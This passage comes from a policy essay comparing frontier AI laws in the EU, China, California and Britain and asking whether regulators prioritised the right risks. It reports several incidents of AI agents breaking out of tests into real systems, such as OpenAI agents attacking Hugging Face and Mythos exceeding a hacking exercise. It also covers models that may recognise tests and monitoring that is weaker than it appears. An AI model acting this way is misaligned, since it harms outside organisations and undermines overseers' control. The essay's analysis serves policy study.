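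This matters a lot for a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks. For example, two developers might have models that each take over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts. If one had promised to delay release after three successes and the other to consider appropriate measures, only the first would clearly break the law by releasing its model the next day. Such a law therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguer promises.

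SB 53 limits this problem in two ways. It lists subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous abilities, and it makes companies explain any important change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Under the EU's code, the AI Office can tell a company that its framework isn't good enough, which is an advantage if the office has the staff to read it properly.

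### Attempts to override the states

Developers often object that they can't follow 50 different state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Senators from both parties worried about losing state protections for children, artists and consumers, and nobody had offered a federal law to replace them.

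President Trump tried another route that December. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked officials to draft a national law that would override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

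The complaint about 50 different laws is stronger for AI in hiring or insurance, where states have taken quite different approaches, than for frontier models. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and a developer could probably use nearly the same framework in both states. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of a state report if the federal standard is at least as strict. The best argument for a national law is that states can't arrange classified testing or export controls, which are federal matters.

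Some members of Congress want a stricter federal law. On 24 September 2026, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. If Congress also passed the House bill to establish CAISI in law, the country would have both a testing centre and a body that could punish developers.

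Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Uuk reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The new majority may well reintroduce the Schatz–Warner bill, but Trump could veto it.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which set out its plans, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers then repeatedly put off a public consultation. In 2025 they considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made agreement harder because the creative industries and AI companies wanted opposite things. They were also reluctant to get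 ahead of the Trump administration, which opposed new rules on American developers.

More than two years after the election, Parliament has not passed such a law. Britain has one of the most experienced public testers of frontier models, but no law that places specific duties on the companies that build them. Its existing laws cover particular uses, such as illegal content on social networks. The delay has had one benefit, because a bill written in 2024 would probably have focused on models at release and might have ignored accidents during internal testing.

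### What each law would have caught

Four cases, three of them real, show how much the choice of design matters.

| Case | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Disputed, because of the exclusion for testing | No, since internal testing is outside the rules | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way |
| A new frontier model can take over a company network | Yes, the developer must test for this | Not reliably | Yes, but the developer sets its own standard |
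| Grok makes sexual images of real people | Partly, with a specific ban since December 2026 | Probably | No |
| A small developer's open-weight model can help make a pathogen | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not reliably | No, if it is below the compute threshold |

Surprisingly for a law about frontier risks, California's SB 53 might not count the attack on Hugging Face by 700 OpenAI agents as a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' escape might qualify under that part, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that it didn't. The vetoed SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request in a way that made critical harm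 more likely. OpenAI would have had much more trouble arguing that the attack did not meet that definition.

On paper, the Chinese test best addresses the Grok images. Its list of risks includes obscene content and violations of people's rights over their own image, and an official has to accept the filing before the service opens. But a developer could pass with mostly written questions and never test image editing. Still, the other designs had no comparable check before launch. The EU code's four compulsory risks do not include sexual images, and California's definition of catastrophe excludes harms that affect thousands of people separately.

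None of the designs deals well with a small model that has one dangerous ability, and if the model is open-weight, a recall can't remove the copies people already have.

### Objections from companies and campaigners

European companies have objected mainly to the timetable. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapped. The Digital Omnibus gave them much of what they wanted for high-risk uses. There was less reason to delay the model duties, because they apply to far fewer companies and most of the leading developers, including Mistral, had already signed the code.

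Developers also argue that rules will slow them down while competitors elsewhere move ahead. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, so a Chinese or American developer gains no advantage there by being based abroad. A company can still delay its best model in Europe or withhold it, which would hurt European customers. California's duties probably add little delay, because they are light and the large developers already wrote frameworks and published test results before the law required it.

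Civil society groups have nearly the opposite complaint. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders to demand full enforcement, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to check these claims independently, including how much compute a company used and whether its test results are correct.

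The AI Office already has the power to demand access and run its own tests, which is the usual reply to the groups, but they are asking for the people and equipment to use that power. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025. Developers have released many more since then.

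## Has attention gone to the risks that matter most?

The EU's AI Office and the national testing institutes don't have enough people to study every danger, so they have to choose. Since 2023 they have mostly studied whether the most capable models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape their developers' control. Some critics think this work neglects people whom AI is already harming. Others think it overlooks simpler systems, examines the model when the danger lies in how people use it, or mainly serves AI companies and national rivalries. Many of the warnings from 2022 and 2023 can now be compared with what happened.

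### Why nobody can rank the risks reliably

A government could simply spend the most on whatever is likely to do the most harm. But it also needs to know how much difference its money would make:

harm prevented = probability × damage × share of the risk that the spending removes

Suppose ministers have £1 million to spend on either of two risks. AI-assisted fraud costs £100 million a year, and the money would prevent 2% of it, saving £2 million. An engineered pandemic would cost £1 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening this year. The money would reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value, for an expected saving of £1 million. Fraud should come first, even though the pandemic's expected damage is ten times greater. But if the chance of a pandemic is really one in 100, the same proportional reduction would save £10 million, and the pandemic should come first.

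Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten. If it were 1% a year, the chance of getting through four years without one would be 96%, and if it were 10% a year, the chance would still be 66%. The absence of a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release is therefore only weak evidence that the lower figure is closer.

Engineers in other industries estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors that traced the ways a disaster could develop, estimated the probability of each step and combined the estimates. This method works if engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling anyway, although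 Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is.

Stanford HAI reported 233 entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023. The database is a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, so the count can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists become more interested in it. It is also more likely to include a fake nude of a celebrity, which makes the news, than a benefit lost because of a faulty risk score, since the person affected may never learn that a computer was involved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

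Even a developer can miss incidents involving its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cyber tests, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems. In August, the company came across records the search had missed, which showed a fourth break-in, in January. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. None of the four break-ins was publicly known in June.

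Successful prevention is even harder to count. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these attempts would have succeeded.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues recommend using simulations, attack tests and the history of other technologies as evidence before harm occurs. They also recommend a reporting system to learn from harm that does occur. This is sensible, but officials must still decide how much weight to give simulated attacks compared with real harm.

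### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both. The editorial's complaint depends on the claim that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which researchers can test.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated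 how likely and how serious these outcomes were.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the critics predicted. In the second, as the critics predicted, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

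This is good evidence about the public, but it may not apply to governments. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a testing institute cannot assign an expert to two full-time jobs, and a parliament that spends a month on frontier models has a month less for software used in hiring. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines immediately after people read them, while politicians heard warnings from advisers and executives for years.

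There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that existential risk distracts from current harms largely unsupported, partly because policy debate about those harms continued and sometimes grew as existential risk became prominent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

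Attention shows signs of narrowing. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and Bengio and colleagues refer readers to a United Nations panel for the wider questions. But the new edition still covers some present harms as well as hypothetical ones, with chapters on criminal uses of AI-generated content, unreliable answers and jobs.

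American policy doesn't fit the distraction theory well. When the commerce secretary redirected CAISI in 2025, his list of priorities left out discrimination and misinformation, but it also left out loss of control, the danger that was supposed to be drawing attention away from them. Politics explains that list better. In Europe, companies had asked for a delay to the rules on high-risk uses because they found the rules unclear, and fear of extinction had little to do with it.

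Separating catastrophic harms from other harms may be part of the problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between them. The two often share a cause. A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak one customer's emails could also make it sabotage a power company, and the same test would find both weaknesses. Sexual images are different, because a laboratory that tests for pathogens and hacking learns nothing about them. The Grok scandal exposed a gap in official testing, but nobody has shown that the staff who worked on biology would otherwise have worked on image generators.

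### Narrow systems

An AI system built for a narrow task can do serious damage even if it is not advanced. Between about 2013 and 2019, Dutch officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after an algorithm had flagged their applications as risky. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that missed two-thirds of cases.

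Whether governments have neglected such systems depends on the system:

| System | Official attention | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Biological design tools | Some tests by AISI; a separate American reporting threshold until January 2025 | No threshold for them in the current EU, Californian or New York rules |
| Welfare algorithms | "High-risk" duties in the EU AI Act; some US state laws on automated decisions | The EU duties will not apply until December 2027 |
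| Face recognition | NIST tests that began long before ChatGPT | No agreed limit on differences in error rates between groups |

Government budgets and staffing for testing foundation models are hard to compare with those for checking narrow AI. AISI has about $80 million a year, but no government publishes a total for narrow AI, because the work is spread among privacy regulators, equality bodies, health agencies and auditors. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in August 2026, but nobody knows how many officials elsewhere in Europe spend part of their time checking narrow systems such as benefits algorithms.

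The critics have a better case on rules, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models are in force and most of its duties for high-risk uses are not. Defenders can reply that laws on discrimination, privacy and medical devices already covered many narrow systems, while almost nothing covered frontier models before 2023. Bommasani and colleagues note that many American states had also set rules for automated decisions with legal effects, beginning with California in 2018, and that Colorado had imposed a duty of care on the developers and users of such systems.

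Older laws do not guarantee protection. The Netherlands had laws against discrimination throughout the benefits scandal, but the parents had no official who could inspect the algorithm and stop it. The postponed EU duties are meant to provide something close to that.

The neglect of biological design tools is the hardest to defend, because governments say they worry about engineered pathogens and consider the danger severe. The focus on foundation models led them away from it.

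### Capability or deployment?

*AI safety is not a model property*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor in March 2024, is the best-known argument against concentrating on models. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To avoid helping, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary business email.

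They made the same argument about biology. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about growing cells or ordering equipment, so a model that could never help terrorists would also be unable to help biologists. On propaganda, they cited research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times as much effect as false ones. A model that produced only true statements could still write those misleading posts.

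They concluded from this that most defences should be outside the model, such as email filters and lists of dangerous websites. They also argued that regulators should ask how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. Independent testers, in their view, should attack models mainly to give early warning of new abilities, since any model can be misused. They allowed a few exceptions, including images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used.

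Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with much of this but objected to the blanket conclusion. Some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so developers have to decide case by case where to put them. Biology supports this reply. A model that refuses detailed help with dangerous pathogens will annoy some legitimate researchers, but the possible harm, unlike that from email, is great enough to justify the refusal.

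In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software flaws but substantial risk when used to make sexual images without consent. They were right to worry about the images. Their judgement about software was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is out of date now that models can take over a simulated company network. However, they also asked testers to watch for models that could automate a whole attack, and AISI does this with its cyber ranges.

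AI agents pose a more basic problem for the argument, which is mostly about people misusing a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had asked them to, and the model was not yet on sale. Context still mattered, because better isolation would have stopped them. But a regulator that examined only products in use would not have examined this model.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations, which change more slowly than models, will determine how quickly AI has effects. Because they also expect highly capable models to be widely available, they want defences that don't depend on every model behaving well. They call resilience, society's ability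 to withstand and recover from misuse, the most neglected part of AI safety.

This argument is persuasive as a criticism of how governments have divided their effort. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so a safeguard in an American chatbot gives defenders a limited time to prepare. If a hospital doesn't use that time to update its software, the safeguard has mostly delayed the attack. But hospitals also need to know what to prepare for, and they can learn that only from tests of the newest models. Capability tests and resilience therefore complement each other, and governments have invested more visibly in the tests.

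### Did the attention serve companies or countries?

Soon after the Bletchley summit, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, called the frontier agenda "safety washing". It objected to the prominence of Elon Musk, whose safety record at his own companies it considered very poor. The suspicion was understandable, since company guests filled nearly every seat at the ministerial roundtable that June.

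AI rules weigh most heavily on large developers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if those developers had promoted fear to shut out competitors. Compute thresholds exempt nearly every start-up, and California adds duties for companies with high revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the strictest American proposal. It seems more likely that companies accepted attention to catastrophic risk and then worked to weaken the duties that came with it.

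A dispute over Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge motives. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that the company had drafted for Congress. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override important parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

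Amodei replied that Anthropic had often made sacrifices for safety. He said it had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and delayed Mythos. He conceded that the company could have handled the draft bill better. Both men can be right, because a company can sincerely want rules and still prefer the ones it finds easiest to follow. Whatever Amodei's motives, a draft from a regulated company needs independent scrutiny.

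National rivalry has had a clearer effect on which risks the public hears about. NIST kept posting material on Chinese models after the administration paused CAISI's public reports in June 2026. Americans can therefore read more official findings about some models from Beijing than about the unreleased ones being tested in California. The security flaws in DeepSeek's models were nonetheless real.

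### Biology: an early warning

In July 2023 Amodei told senators that within two or three years, models might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that claim two years later. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

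The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models seemed to help with some steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

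The trial cannot show that AI made no difference. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial could detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the share of novices who succeeded from 6.6% to about 12%. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

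The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to solve those problems too, so the trial makes an attack look easier than it is. But it may understate the danger in other ways, because the models date from mid-2025, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and specialised biology tools have since improved.

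Attention to biology came early, before models gave novices much measurable help in a laboratory. AISI found a large benefit when novices only had to write a protocol, and the contrast suggests that written tests exaggerate what people can do at the bench. The early attention was probably well timed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and Amodei says Anthropic has since seen worrying results in its own trials. A government that had waited for an attack would have had no safeguards to build on, but leaving out the specialised tools was a mistake.

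### Cyberattacks: good tests, late help for defenders

The AI Council's forecast of December 2022 has held up well. The Council predicted that within two to five years someone would train a model that could scan code for weaknesses and write attacks. Mythos Preview, which could do both, arrived a little over three years after the forecast.

Attackers had begun to use AI before then. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, from AI companies' security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. A company can best see misuse of its own services, so this evidence probably misses many attackers who run open-weight models themselves. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

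The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its records are more direct evidence of what models can do, because the systems were real and not built as an exercise. They partly answer the objection that official hacking tests are only simulations. But four cases can't show how often a model would succeed or how it would do against a well-defended target.

This case gives some support to both sides of the argument about capability and deployment. Officials were right to measure how well models find software flaws, because that ability was about to matter. But once a flaw is public, safety depends on how quickly thousands of organisations install an update. If 95% of a million affected websites installed it within a week, 50,000 would still be open to attack.

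Governments examined the models' hacking ability in good time but were late to help defenders repair software flaws. AISI was publishing results on cyber tasks by May 2024, but the United States did not order a process for giving defenders early access to new models until June 2026, after Mythos had forced it to act. That process concentrates on critical infrastructure, so the government is unlikely to choose a small business as a trusted partner, even if the business's website has the same flaw as a bank's.

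### Persuasion: looking too hard at false content

Governments worried early on that AI would flood elections with lies, and several official projects, including NIST's contests, focus on detecting AI-generated text and images. Conversations with AI probably deserve more of this attention.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested a different kind of test in *AI safety is not a model property*. They thought testers who want to learn what propagandists could soon do might have to build a bot that can hold a persuasive conversation about politics over a long period. Such a bot could mislead people using only true statements, so a tool that looks for false ones would not stop it.

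Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. A propagandist could therefore replace paid writers with a model. But participants in an experiment have agreed to give the content their attention, and people outside an experiment may scroll past it.

In AISI's trials, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a web search. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot set up to change people's minds.

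Governments paid attention to AI persuasion early, but that attention was partly misdirected. Detecting AI-written news doesn't help people who are misled by a chatbot they know they are talking to. AISI deserves credit for studying conversations directly. The American government has moved away from the subject, except for Chinese propaganda. Fraud also works by persuasion, but the data on AI-enabled scams are so poor that nobody can say whether it gets the priority it deserves.

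### Misalignment: early in theory, late in the laboratory

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. This was the main worry behind the 2023 extinction statement, when hardly any practical examples existed. By the summer of 2026 there were several, most of them from tests rather than products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one at AISI, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

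Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's own models as low. It argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong. The report also lists ways this argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

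Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

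The reviewers' reason matters more than their rating. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, it will lose that protection as it improves. A well-aligned model may stay safe, although someone would have to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests.

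The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also has limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Misalignment in general drew attention very early, but the form it first took in practice, agents escaping from tests, drew attention late. The EU's law excludes testing before release, the American review begins shortly before release, and AISI tightened its own arrangements only after the damage. The US Senate held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September 2026, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. METR's president gave evidence there, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). By then, Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

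The next warning may be about AI that speeds up AI research, which could shorten the time available to deal with everything else. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from this was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions make it harder for readers outside the company to judge for themselves how urgent the problem is.
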